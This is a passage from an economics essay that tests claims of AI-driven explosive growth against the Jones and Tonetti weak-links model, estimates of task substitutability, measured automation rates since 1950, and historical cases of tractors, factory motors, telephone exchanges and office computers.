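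Keeping up also gets harder as an explosion proceeds. When growth accelerates, C/L rises by a larger factor each year, so x has to fall by a larger factor too. As C/L approaches infinity, x has to approach zero, which again requires full automation. The formula doesn't guarantee that automation will speed up in this way. That depends on what sets the pace of automation, and models differ on whether it is costs, data or something else.

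Some tasks may never be automated. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which people keep 5% of tasks forever. Their examples of work that people will probably do for at least several more decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If 5% of tasks stay human, x can never fall below 1/19. In the worked example with σ = 0.5, automation can then hold η at 50% only until C/L has grown 361-fold. After that, η falls towards zero as C/L grows, because no more tasks can be automated.

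At tenfold growth a year, AI labour would increase 361-fold in about two and a half years. Cutting the permanently human share of tasks from 5% to 1% extends the time only to four years. So even a very small human share would end an explosion quickly if AI labour kept growing at its present rate and automation kept pace until then.

Output could still rise a great deal before the remaining tasks limit growth. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited productivity at 95% of tasks raises output 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, again assuming that nobody changes jobs. If people initially did every task and could all move into the last 5%, each remaining task would get twenty times as much labour and output would rise 72-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a per cent a year, based on introspection.

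It also matters which sector the permanently human tasks are in. Human kindergarten teaching does not slow automated chip research, and with σ at 1, chip research can pass the threshold by itself. A permanently human task within research, such as choosing which questions to pursue, would stop the technological loop. If the human tasks were all in care and teaching, technology could still explode without GDP doing so, unless the new technology also made carers and teachers vastly more productive.

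### How low is σ?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide between economists and AI researchers largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. How much they do depends on σ, and there is less direct evidence on σ than either camp's confidence might suggest.

Most of the evidence on σ comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3, along with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. They treat these as upper bounds on σ because firms can hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it would be with a fixed division of tasks. The argument is sound, so σ in ordinary production is probably well below 1.

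Their growth accounting cannot determine σ more precisely. In it, automation raises labour productivity by the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), so a high σ with slow automation fits the data as well as a low σ with fast automation. At the pace of automation they measure, a σ of 0.5 would mean that all other sources of progress together, including people getting better at their tasks, had lowered productivity by at least 0.9% a year since 1950, which seems unlikely. But if automation was half as fast as they estimate, those sources could have raised productivity by as much as 1.1% a year at a σ of 0.3.

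The falling share of income that goes to computers is the most interesting evidence, because it covers an increase in abundance nearly as dramatic as AI's. But it shows less about σ than it first appears to, because the decline has two possible explanations. If computing power per worker grew a thousandfold while computers' share fell only from 4.3% to 3.0%, then either σ is much closer to 1 than to 0.3, or computers took on new tasks. With σ at 0.3 and no new tasks, their share would have fallen practically to zero. The first explanation requires a σ of about 0.95 if computers took on no new tasks. The second allows a low σ, but requires that for a quarter of a century computers spread to new tasks almost fast enough to satisfy the speed condition.

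Both explanations are more favourable to Davidson and colleagues' argument than the falling share alone. If σ is 0.95, even tenfold growth in AI labour would require x to fall by only about 11% a year. If σ is low, computers would be a precedent for automation nearly keeping pace with an input whose price was falling rapidly. This precedent is limited because computers kept a weight of about 3%, and a weight of 3% in every sector is far below the threshold.

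Choosing 0.5 instead of 0.3 does not change the race much. At tenfold growth, it lowers the required yearly fall in x from 80% to 68%, which is still extremely fast. Only a value close to 1 would make the condition easy to meet.

These estimates don't show whether research has such a value or a much lower one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas come from spending part of the economy's ordinary output, so research has the same σ as everything else, and machines take over research tasks at the same rate as tasks in farming and retail. Davidson and colleagues let the automated share of tasks differ between kinds of research. If AI automates software and chip research much sooner than the rest of the economy, as AI companies intend, Jones and Tonetti's assumption understates the feedback.

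### Redesigning around a missing task

A more basic objection to weak links is that a task may be essential to one way of making something and unnecessary in another. Office work once depended on typists, but dictation largely disappeared when people began to write their own drafts on computers. A model that treated typing up dictation as essential would have wrongly predicted a serious bottleneck.

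Jones and Tonetti's distinction between tasks and procedures offers a partial answer. They would say that the essential task was producing a document, and that dictation was one procedure for doing it. On this view, reorganisation is part of automation, and σ describes only the purposes that no redesign can avoid. They also tried a version of the model in which new products bring new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated but left many of the predictions unchanged.

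The answer is reasonable as theory, but it makes the pace of automation harder to measure. Suppose a sector has ten tasks, five of which AI does, and a redesign makes two of the human tasks unnecessary. AI now does five tasks out of eight, so f rises from 50% to 63% and x falls by 40%, although AI has not taken on any new tasks. A fixed list of tasks would show no change. Jones and Tonetti built their historical lists by asking a language model for tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, which excludes any task that became unnecessary in between. Their automation rates may therefore be too low for comparison with the speed condition, by an unknown amount.

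Redesign can also add human work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* recounts Acemoglu and Restrepo's proposal that growth has been stable because people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. If AI creates new work in checking its output or deciding what it should do, x rises again. If an AI system drafts a thousand contracts a day but each one needs a lawyer's signature, x is still higher than expected. Whether that signature is essential depends on courts and insurers as much as on the AI.

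## Growth accounting: the measured pace of automation since 1950

In the historical half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of all tasks in US private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. The estimates cover machines of every kind, from combine harvesters to payroll software, so AI accounts for only a small part of this automation.

| Year | Automated share, all machines | Average automation rate since the row above |
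|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | – |
| 1975 | 55% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 72% | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 81% | 1.7% |

The automated share of tasks rose by almost 0.9 percentage points a year before 1975 and by only 0.4 after 2000. But the pace has hardly changed when measured as a percentage of the tasks people still did. It averages 1.7% a year over the whole period, which halves the human share every 40 years. Neither the personal computer nor the internet produced a visible jump. The economist Robin Hanson and Keller Scholl also found no sign, in a separate study of all US jobs, that deep learning had set off a revolution in automation, as Hanson recounts in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*. They were writing before today's language models.

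### Labelling tasks with a language model

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each sector, but keeping the judgements consistent across people, decades and tasks would have been a major project. They instead used Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research assignments, and call the resulting measurement "heroic".

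They first had the tool list 100 or 150 essential tasks for a sector. Each task had to be something that people could in principle do, and that the sector needed in 1950 as well as today. For motor vehicles, examples include assembling engines, installing windscreens and managing the factory. The tool then estimated, at ten-year intervals, how far machines had taken over each task, using fractions such as 35% for partly automated ones. The automated share is the unweighted average across the list.

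### From task counts to productivity

Everything else comes from official industry accounts, which cover 1950 to 2023 for private business, 1950 to 2021 for farming, and 1987 to 2017 for four other sectors. They record each sector's output, its capital and labour, and how its income is split between the two. Economists use these figures to calculate growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that does not come from added capital and labour. In private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year.

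Jones and Tonetti split that figure into the growth of labour's productivity, 2.3% a year, and the growth of capital's, −1.0% a year. Weighted by their shares of income, 65% and 35%, the two average 1.2%. Automation explains why capital's figure is negative despite seven decades of better machinery. When firms hand more tasks to machines, they spread their capital over more tasks and their labour over fewer, so each automated task gets less capital and each remaining human task gets more labour. This makes capital look less productive and labour look more productive, even if neither has changed at any single task. The economist Alwyn Young had already found this pattern in US data.

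The concentration effect is at least the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). With automation at 1.7% a year and σ at 0.3, the effect is at least about 2.4% a year, slightly more than all the growth in labour's productivity. Everything else that could have raised labour's productivity, including people getting better at their tasks and firms making better products, therefore contributed at most −0.1% a year in total. Nearly all TFP growth must then have come from machines improving at the tasks they do. Since capital receives only 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

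The finding that people improved so little is more plausible given that the official accounts have already subtracted the effect of longer education, and that the model counts a better computer as a better machine, not a better worker. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates are than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

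The "at least" in these results depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. They defend it with the roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines. Tasks that people do badly take a lot of labour, so they are expensive to leave to people and attractive to automate. The argument is reasonable, but Jones and Tonetti leave testing it to future work. If firms mostly automated tasks that used little labour, automation contributed less than they estimate.

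### Differences between sectors

The same method gives these results for six sectors, including private business as a whole. All figures except those in the last column are percentages or percentage points per year.

| Sector | Automation rate | TFP growth | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost without further automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
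| Agriculture | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Retail | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Software | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |
| Computers | 4.2 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |

Machines now do about half the tasks in retail and more than 85% in computer and electronics manufacturing. Software is grouped with newspapers and books in these accounts, under publishing. Publishing's automation rate has risen substantially since 1987, but it is a poor guide to how fast programming itself has changed.

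Faster automation did not reliably go with faster productivity growth. Software automated its remaining tasks at nearly twice retail's pace, but productivity grew at almost the same rate in both. Farming automated more slowly than car manufacturing, but its productivity grew almost twice as fast. The figures for machines' lead are sensitive to error, especially in retail, where capital receives only 20% of income. The method divides by that share, which multiplies any error in the other figures by five.

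### Freezing automation in 1950

The last column of the table comes from a thought experiment in which machines in private business take over no more tasks after 1950 but keep improving at their actual rate. Tasks already automated would have become extremely cheap. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to practically nothing, instead of rising to 42%, because nearly all costs would have been in the tasks that people still did. Further improvements to the machines would then have hardly mattered. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. By that figure, TFP would have risen by around 12% in 73 years, when it actually rose by about 140%.

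The loss for computers is only 20% because most of the sector's growth lies outside the automation term. As much as 9.0 of its 12.8 percentage points of growth could have come from people improving and from other sources, which the experiment leaves unchanged. The most likely of these other sources is better products. A factory that makes faster chips produces more in the accounts, even if people and machines divide the work as before. As much as 1.5 of farming's 3.3 points also came from elsewhere. Capital also receives about 66% of farm income, so even without further automation its share would have fallen only to 13%, and better tractors would have kept raising productivity for longer. The losses for computers, software, retail and motor vehicles are also smaller because Jones and Tonetti freeze automation there in 1987 instead of 1950, which leaves less time for losses to build up.

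The starting date matters so much because it determines which later improvements count as gains from automation. On the narrowest definition, which counts only the switch to a machine, automation contributed nothing, because the machine initially costs as much as the labor it replaces. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much new firms contribute to growth. Apple and Google added almost nothing in their first year but a great deal afterwards. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half", which is closer to the result for the sectors frozen in 1987 than to the result for private business since 1950.

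The experiment also assumes that inventors would have behaved the same way without further automation, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is probably untrue. Inventors might have put more effort into tools and methods that help people at their own tasks, which would have made the loss smaller. They might also have lost interest in improving machines that nobody could put to new uses. The 87% therefore divides up the growth that happened, and is a poor estimate of what would have happened without further automation.

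### How much depends on σ and the labels

For private business, the results change as follows when Jones and Tonetti vary their two main inputs.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation stops in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | a few per cent |

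A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. Automation accounts for more than half of growth across the range of σ. Halving the automation rate weakens this result far more than varying σ does. Jones and Tonetti leave the last entry in the table blank, but it can be calculated. With a lead of 0.1 points and a 35% share of income, machines' faster improvement would explain less than 0.1 points of growth a year, so the guaranteed loss is close to zero. The true loss could be larger, since these figures are minimums, but that could no longer be shown from the evidence.

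Earlier drafts show the same sensitivity. In January, Jones and Tonetti presented *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) with a σ of 0.5. With that value, machines' lead was at least 5 points in every sector, and halving the automation rate still left a loss of 45%. The minimum lead is now about 3 points, although the automation rates have not changed. The draft of 29 March includes a warning that the numbers may change, and they may have changed again, since Bayesian Investor, writing in July, attributes to the paper an elasticity of 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2% a year. That revision would make little difference, because the calculation uses only the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), which is 2.5% with the newer numbers and 2.4% with the older ones.

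The results therefore depend mostly on the labels. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the labelling many times to measure how much the answers vary, but so far the rates have no margin of error. The January slides mention Google's Gemini as a second labeller but give no separate results for it. The published prompt for motor vehicles also includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably left over from the agricultural version. This mistake may not have affected the results, but it suggests how preliminary the measurement is.

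A language model could also produce a steadier history than the real one. If there is good evidence on a task for 1950 and 2017 but little in between, the model is likely to fill the gap with a smooth path, and averaging 150 smooth paths gives a stable automation rate even if the true rate had varied. The lack of a jump in the 1990s is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, at least until someone checks a sample of the labels against factory records or trade histories.

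Equal weighting also makes the measured automation rate depend on how a list divides work into tasks, and nothing in the economy determines which division is right. Jones and Tonetti argue that equal weighting is correct in their model, because a task's importance is already part of how productive people and machines are at it, but that doesn't settle how to divide the tasks. Suppose people do five of the ten tasks on a list, including management, and machines take over one of the other four in a given year. The automation rate is 20%. If the list had split management into four tasks, people would have started with eight, and the same event would give a rate of 12.5%.

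In work from 2024 that Jones and Tonetti discuss, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu inferred the automated share from industry data instead of labelling tasks. They assumed that productivity grew only through automation and better machines. For manufacturing, they found that machines' average productivity at their tasks had barely grown since 1960. Their assumption is more restrictive, since it rules out people getting better at anything. Still, two reasonable methods give conflicting results on the central finding of the historical accounting, that machines improved quickly.

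### Historical speed against required speed

The speed condition concerns x, the number of human tasks per machine task. Jones and Tonetti's shares imply that x fell from 2.03 in 1950 to 0.23 in 2023, or about 3% a year. Dividing that rate by (1 − σ), which is 0.7, implies that automation could keep up if machines grew about 4% a year relative to labour. This calculation uses their estimates, but they do not report the result.

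In the accounts, capital per unit of labour grew by roughly 3% a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, so the work machines could do grew nearly 7% a year relative to what people could do. Capital's share of income did not fall, so automation offset faster growth than the simple formula implies it could. The formula spreads machines evenly over the tasks they do, but in Jones and Tonetti's accounting, a newly automated task in recent decades takes several times as much capital as the average automated one, because machines are only just good enough at it. Each new task therefore does more to support capital's share than the formula allows for.

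The figure, whether 4% or 7%, is tiny compared with the growth of AI labour. If AI labour grows tenfold a year and σ is 0.3, x would have to fall by 80% a year to keep AI's weight constant. Historically, it fell by 3% a year. By the simple formula, even the computer sector kept up with growth of only 8% or 9% a year.

This comparison mixes two measures. Jones and Tonetti's share counts all machines, while the theory's share counts only AI, as a fraction of the tasks that workers used to do. If AI took over 13% of the tasks that people still did in 2023, the all-machine share would rise only from 81% to about 83.5%. A large change in AI's role could therefore look small in the historical series. AI can also replace older machines, as when a language model replaces conventional translation software. This raises AI's share of tasks without changing the all-machine share.

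At the historical rate, machines of all kinds automate 13% of the remaining tasks in about eight years. If AI did all of this automation, the economy would reach the threshold that applies when σ is 1. But for AI to keep its weight at 13% while AI labour grew tenfold a year, its share of tasks would have to rise from 13% to 43% in one year. At the historical rate, that increase would take about 24 years.

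Automation could still proceed faster than it has in the past. Firms automate a task when machines become cheap enough relative to people, so machines that improve faster should spread faster. The computer sector fits this pattern well. Its machines had about 2.6 times the lead over people that machines had in private business as a whole, and it automated tasks about 2.5 times as fast. Retail does not fit, because its machines had a very large estimated lead but it automated tasks more slowly than any other sector. Perhaps shops had much better machines for a few tasks and none for the others.

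Bayesian Investor objects that the record is weak evidence about AI, because machine learning shifted about a decade ago from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks, and the data for Jones and Tonetti's sectors end between 2017 and 2023. The criticism about dates is fair. A series that ends in 2023 cannot show what language models have done since, and its steady pace mostly reflects tractors, assembly robots and conventional software, though it does show how large a break with the past AI would have to be.

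### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks for people offset automation, but Jones and Tonetti's fixed list of tasks leaves these out. In Bazzichi and colleagues' summary of Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument, people have a comparative advantage in the new tasks, meaning they are better suited to them relative to machines, and demand for labour recovers.

New tasks that only people do would make the fall in x slower. Suppose private business needed 100 tasks in 1950, of which people did 67 then and 19 in 2023. If the economy has since gained 20 such new tasks, people now do 39 tasks and machines do 81, and x has fallen by 2% a year instead of 3%. To offset automation completely, the economy would have needed to gain about 145 new tasks, which would be nearly 60% of all its tasks today.

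Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as a new task. Jones and Tonetti would call managing a company's social media accounts a new procedure for a task that already existed in 1950, telling customers about products. New tasks are rare under this broad definition, but a list drawn from job advertisements would include many. Capital's share of income does not show which of the two accounts is right, because both can explain its stability up to 2000. The share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti's explanation for the stability is that cheaper machines offset the spread of automation, while in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account new work for people offset it.

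The two accounts lead to different readings of past growth. New tasks usually arise because they help make something people value more, so they can raise output directly. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, these gains would fall under the other sources of productivity growth, which their estimates suggest contributed almost nothing. If new human tasks mean that the true automation rate was lower than measured, those other sources could have contributed more. At half the measured rate, they could explain nearly all of TFP growth since 1950.

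New tasks are also distinct from the expansion of old ones. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, warns that when machines take over part of a job, the remaining tasks may grow and new ones may appear. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for growth in the remaining tasks but not for new ones.

A fixed list of tasks could overstate or understate the historical fall in x, because new human tasks raise x and vanished ones lower it. Measuring both effects would require a new list for each decade, based on what people and machines did at the time.

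## Case histories: how long earlier automation waves took

Counts of horses, motors and telephones can help explain why automation was slow in a particular place, which averages for the whole economy can't. The counts also don't depend on a language model's judgement. A machine may spread slowly because it works badly, because people are still cheaper, or because firms must reorganise before it is much use to them. The distinction matters for AI because even a very capable, very cheap system may do little for a firm still organised around people.

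### Farm tractors

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. In 1910 these animals were worth about 25% of a year's farm output and tractors 0.3%. By 1960 the animals were worth 1% and tractors 13.5%. Tractor adoption sped up only after 1940. This puzzled economists because a tractor's inflation-adjusted price was about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s.

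Many blamed the slow adoption of tractors on obstacles such as scarce credit. Sally Clarke estimated that for every corn-belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't. But in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Manuelli and Seshadri simulated farmers who face no such obstacles and always choose the most profitable mix of horses, tractors and labour, and found that real farmers may not have been slow to adopt.

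Manuelli and Seshadri's index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the price of a tractor stayed roughly level. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses need more labour than a tractor for the same work, so rising wages made horses the more expensive choice. In their model, farmers facing the actual prices and wages bought tractors at close to the historical pace. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model had about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall was much larger when quality was held at its 1910 level.

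Tractors and horses were close substitutes, with an elasticity of about 5.5, so small changes in cost could lead many farmers to switch from one to the other. This is compatible with a σ below 1, because the 5.5 measures substitution between two ways of doing the same task, while σ measures substitution between different tasks.

The model fits the data closely partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose several parameters to match the data in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests it. They also averaged prices over five years, partly to stand in for the cost of adjusting, and after 1940 farmers gave up horses much faster in the model than in reality. Real farmers were probably somewhat slow to react, but most of the delay came from waiting for a tractor good enough to be worth buying at the wages of the time. Reorganisation played a smaller part, perhaps mainly on Southern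 plantations worked by tenants.

Tractors eventually did nearly all the pulling that animals had done, but pulling was only part of farm work. The number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6 million in 1960. Farm TFP rose 2.3-fold over the same period, or about 1.7% a year. In the model, sources other than tractors account for a 1.6-fold rise, so tractors would account for roughly two-fifths of the growth.

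### Electric motors in factories

In an 1880s factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected each machine to it. The shaft turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electric motors replaced this system.

Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower arrived in 1885. Most early users replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the existing shafts and belts. This saved little money, because fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, and all the costs of driving machinery together made up less than a tenth.

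In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which removed the shafts. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single storey, and use overhead cranes where belts had been in the way. Engineers reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so they may describe the best cases, but national productivity later rose too.

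| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity for machinery | Average yearly fall in the share of other power |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | – |
| 1909 | 25% | 2% |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 4% |
| 1929 | 78% | 8% |

The last row probably overstates electricity's progress. When every machine has its own motor, each motor must be large enough for that machine's heaviest load, so total motor capacity can be five to seven times what a shared motor would need for the same work.

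By 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but large plants still did better with steam. Electricity prices fell substantially after 1914–1917, when large regional power stations took over from generators in individual factories (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Even so, scrapping a serviceable factory built for steam was often unprofitable. The investment boom of the 1920s finally gave many firms a reason to build new factories. Industrial wages had also risen 50% to 70% faster than prices within a decade, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. At least one shoe factory in Maine still used shafts and belts in 1962.

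Total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Output per unit of capital had halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half over the next ten years. TFP in farming, which still relied mostly on horses, rose by only 14% in the same decade, compared with 76% in manufacturing.

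Electric motors already provided half of factory power before most of this growth began. The delay resembles the theoretical result that a sector can automate a large share of its work before it benefits much, but the cause is different. David and Wright attribute the surge to new factory layouts and a more stable, better-selected workforce, so electricity alone does not explain it. TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by only 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year, because manufacturing was just one part of it.

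### Automatic telephone exchanges

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, replaced its last operator-run exchange in 1978, 89 years later.

AT&T faced few of the usual obstacles to automation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that it had capital, expert managers, its own telephone equipment factory, and detailed knowledge of the technology. It tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they offered neither real savings nor better service. By about 1917 the switches could match operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T recommended them for large cities. Its first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

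The machine's shortcomings therefore explain much of the first thirty years. But AT&T also had to change nearly everything connected with switching, because it had designed its whole business around operators. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they couldn't enter the name on a dial that had only digits. Adding letters beside the digits let them dial the start of the name. AT&T also needed new telephones, directories, billing methods and sometimes buildings, and customers had to learn to dial.

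Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might reject a machine that would save money on its own task. Suppose billing and the switching it depends on together cost 1 per call. Automating either task saves 0.1, and using the same method for both, whether people or machines, saves 0.15 because the two tasks then fit together. If people do both tasks, automating only one saves 0.1 but loses the 0.15, so the cost per call rises by 0.05.

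| Who does the work | Cost per call |
|---|---|
| People do both | 0.85 |
| Machines switch calls, people do the billing | 0.90 |
| Machines do both | 0.65 |

Automating only the switching makes the company worse off, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. Automating both is best, but the company must pay for all the changes at once. The numbers are invented to illustrate how automation could stall for years and then change a whole workplace quickly.

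After AT&T solved these problems, the share of its telephones on dial reached 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The share still served by operators fell by about 3% a year, then 5%. Converting the other 40% took until 1978, mainly because automatic switching saved little in small towns. In a network of 45,000 subscribers, an operator might have to make any of a billion connections. The saving from automation rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so a town a tenth the size would save only about a hundredth as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some automatic switching, but only 7% of those outside the largest 500 did.

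Wages seem to have mattered less for telephone automation than for the adoption of tractors. AT&T complained about the cost of hiring, but it did not automate earlier in cities where a larger share of young women already had jobs. Its position as a regulated monopoly may partly explain the timing, although the regulations generally rewarded capital investment. Where the state ran the telephones, the time from the first automatic exchange to the closure of the last manual one was 64 years in Britain and 79 in Australia.

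Dial switching never replaced all of the operators' work. When smaller cities switched to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. The telephone industry had roughly 190,000 operators in 1930, well under 1% of American workers, so replacing them could barely have affected national growth.

The gains also depended on where displaced workers went. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were operators when their telephone exchange was automated were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

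### Office computing

Large organisations began using computers for office work in the 1950s, when the machines were expensive and suited mainly to bulk calculations and records. The US Internal Revenue Service adopted them in the 1960s because the number of tax returns and the complexity of the tax code were overwhelming its clerks. Feigenbaum and Gross recount that the agency needed a new system for identifying taxpayers and moved work from local branches to central offices. Computing became cheap enough for small offices only with the personal computer in the 1980s.

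*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes economists' confusion when measured technical progress nearly vanished just as major innovations in microelectronics and communications were appearing. American labour productivity grew almost twice as fast in the decade after 1995 as in the two decades before, but then slowed again.

Part of the explanation may be that statistics miss much of the work of reorganising. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures around a new computer system. It sells 10% less while paying for the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the new procedures are a valuable investment. In later years the procedures help the firm produce more, but because they were never recorded as an asset, its measured productivity growth is overstated. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson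 call this dip and recovery the "productivity J-curve".

The delay in the J-curve is real. In the example, customers received less during the year of reorganisation, and the benefits came later. If firms adapt to AI in the same way, weak productivity figures in the early years would not show whether AI was succeeding or failing.

Computing is the closest of the four cases to AI and the hardest to measure, because a computer does many different tasks and no clear event marked the end of manual office work. Computers account for only about 3% of private business income, even though few offices could work without them. Jones estimates that computers took about 50 years to change the economy, the same as electricity, and long-run growth in income per person stayed near 2% throughout.

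The four histories separate the obstacles roughly as follows, with the dates for computing the least certain.

| Machine | First use | Worked well enough | Paid for most users | Firms had reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | by 1910 | improving until the 1950s | 1940s | little change needed |
| Factory motor | 1883 | 1885 | about 1920 | 1920s |
| Automatic exchange | 1889 | about 1917 | 1920s in cities, up to the 1970s in small towns | 1920s |
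| Office computer | 1950s | 1960s for bulk records | 1980s | 1990s |

### How fast technologies usually spread

Economists often measure diffusion by the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. Manuelli and Seshadri cite an average of 15 years for 21 innovations, and a range of 15 to 30 years for most of another 265. Steam locomotives took 54 years, diesel locomotives took 25, and hybrid corn took between 4 and 12.

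These figures can be compared with the theory's speed condition. Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve on which the number of non-users per user falls by the same percentage each year. Between 10% and 90% adoption, that number falls from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. If the share of users stands for the share of tasks that machines do, the number of non-users per user is the same as x, the number of human tasks per machine task.

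| Time from 10% to 90% | Example | Yearly fall in x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | hybrid corn at its fastest | 67% |
| 12 years | hybrid corn at its slowest | 31% |
| 15 years | average of 21 innovations | 25% |
| 25 years | diesel locomotives | 16% |
| 54 years | steam locomotives | 8% |

If AI labour grew tenfold a year relative to human labour and σ were 0.5, AI would have to go from 10% to 90% of tasks in just under four years to keep its weight from falling. Hybrid corn spread at that pace at its fastest. If σ were 0.3, AI would have less than three years. But if AI labour only doubled each year and σ were 0.5, AI would have nearly 13 years, a pace only slightly faster than the average of the 21 innovations. Whether the required pace is unprecedented or fairly ordinary therefore depends largely on how fast AI labour grows.

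The comparison favors AI because it understates how long earlier automation took. A technology can reach 90% of its users while doing only a small part of their work, as hybrid corn did on farms. The lag also leaves out the early years of development before 10% adoption, which lasted more than three decades for automatic exchanges.

Evidence from many countries suggests that adoption lags have shortened. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopted a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they used it. The number of people who have tried AI can therefore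 be a misleading measure of automation, which depends on how much of the work AI does.

Hybrid corn also shows that fast adoption tends to require little change in how people work. Farmers bought it as seed and planted it much as they had planted ordinary corn, with no new buildings or methods. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread quickly, as Feigenbaum and Gross note, because doctors could use them without changing much else about medical practice.

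### Machines that helped to make better machines

Some of these technologies contributed to their own improvement. In the early 1890s, General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, drove its machinery with 43 electric motors. Cheaper motors therefore made electrical equipment cheaper to produce, a small version of the economic feedback loop. But Devine puts the cost of driving machinery at closer to 5% than 10% of all production costs. Even free power would have made the next motor only about 5% cheaper, and a 5% saving on motors would have lowered the cost of power by less than 5%. Better factory layouts saved far more, but a factory gains only once from each redesign.

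Electricity also helped research, mostly in the industries that used it. David and Wright describe how a widely used technology makes research more productive in the sectors that build on it. For example, a manufacturer could develop new products and processes around electric motors. This spreads the benefits through the economy but does much less to speed up research on electricity itself.

Computers came closer to being a self-improving technology. Engineers have relied on them for decades to design chips and test the designs before manufacture, and no team could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Feedback should also be strongest in chip research. With returns of 5, a weight of 20% in that field is enough for explosive growth, and computers do far more than 20% of the calculations.

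But if σ in chip research is below 1, the weight of computers can be much lower than their share of the calculations, because progress also depends on engineers' decisions and on manufacturing equipment. If their weight was 10%, each 1% increase in computing would have led to a further 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. The feedback would have doubled the effect of other progress without making growth explosive. If computers instead had a weight of about 3% in all four sectors of the explosion condition, each round would have added about 23% as much as the one before, for a total of only about 1.3%. Growth in the number of chip researchers and in spending on equipment could then explain most of the progress.

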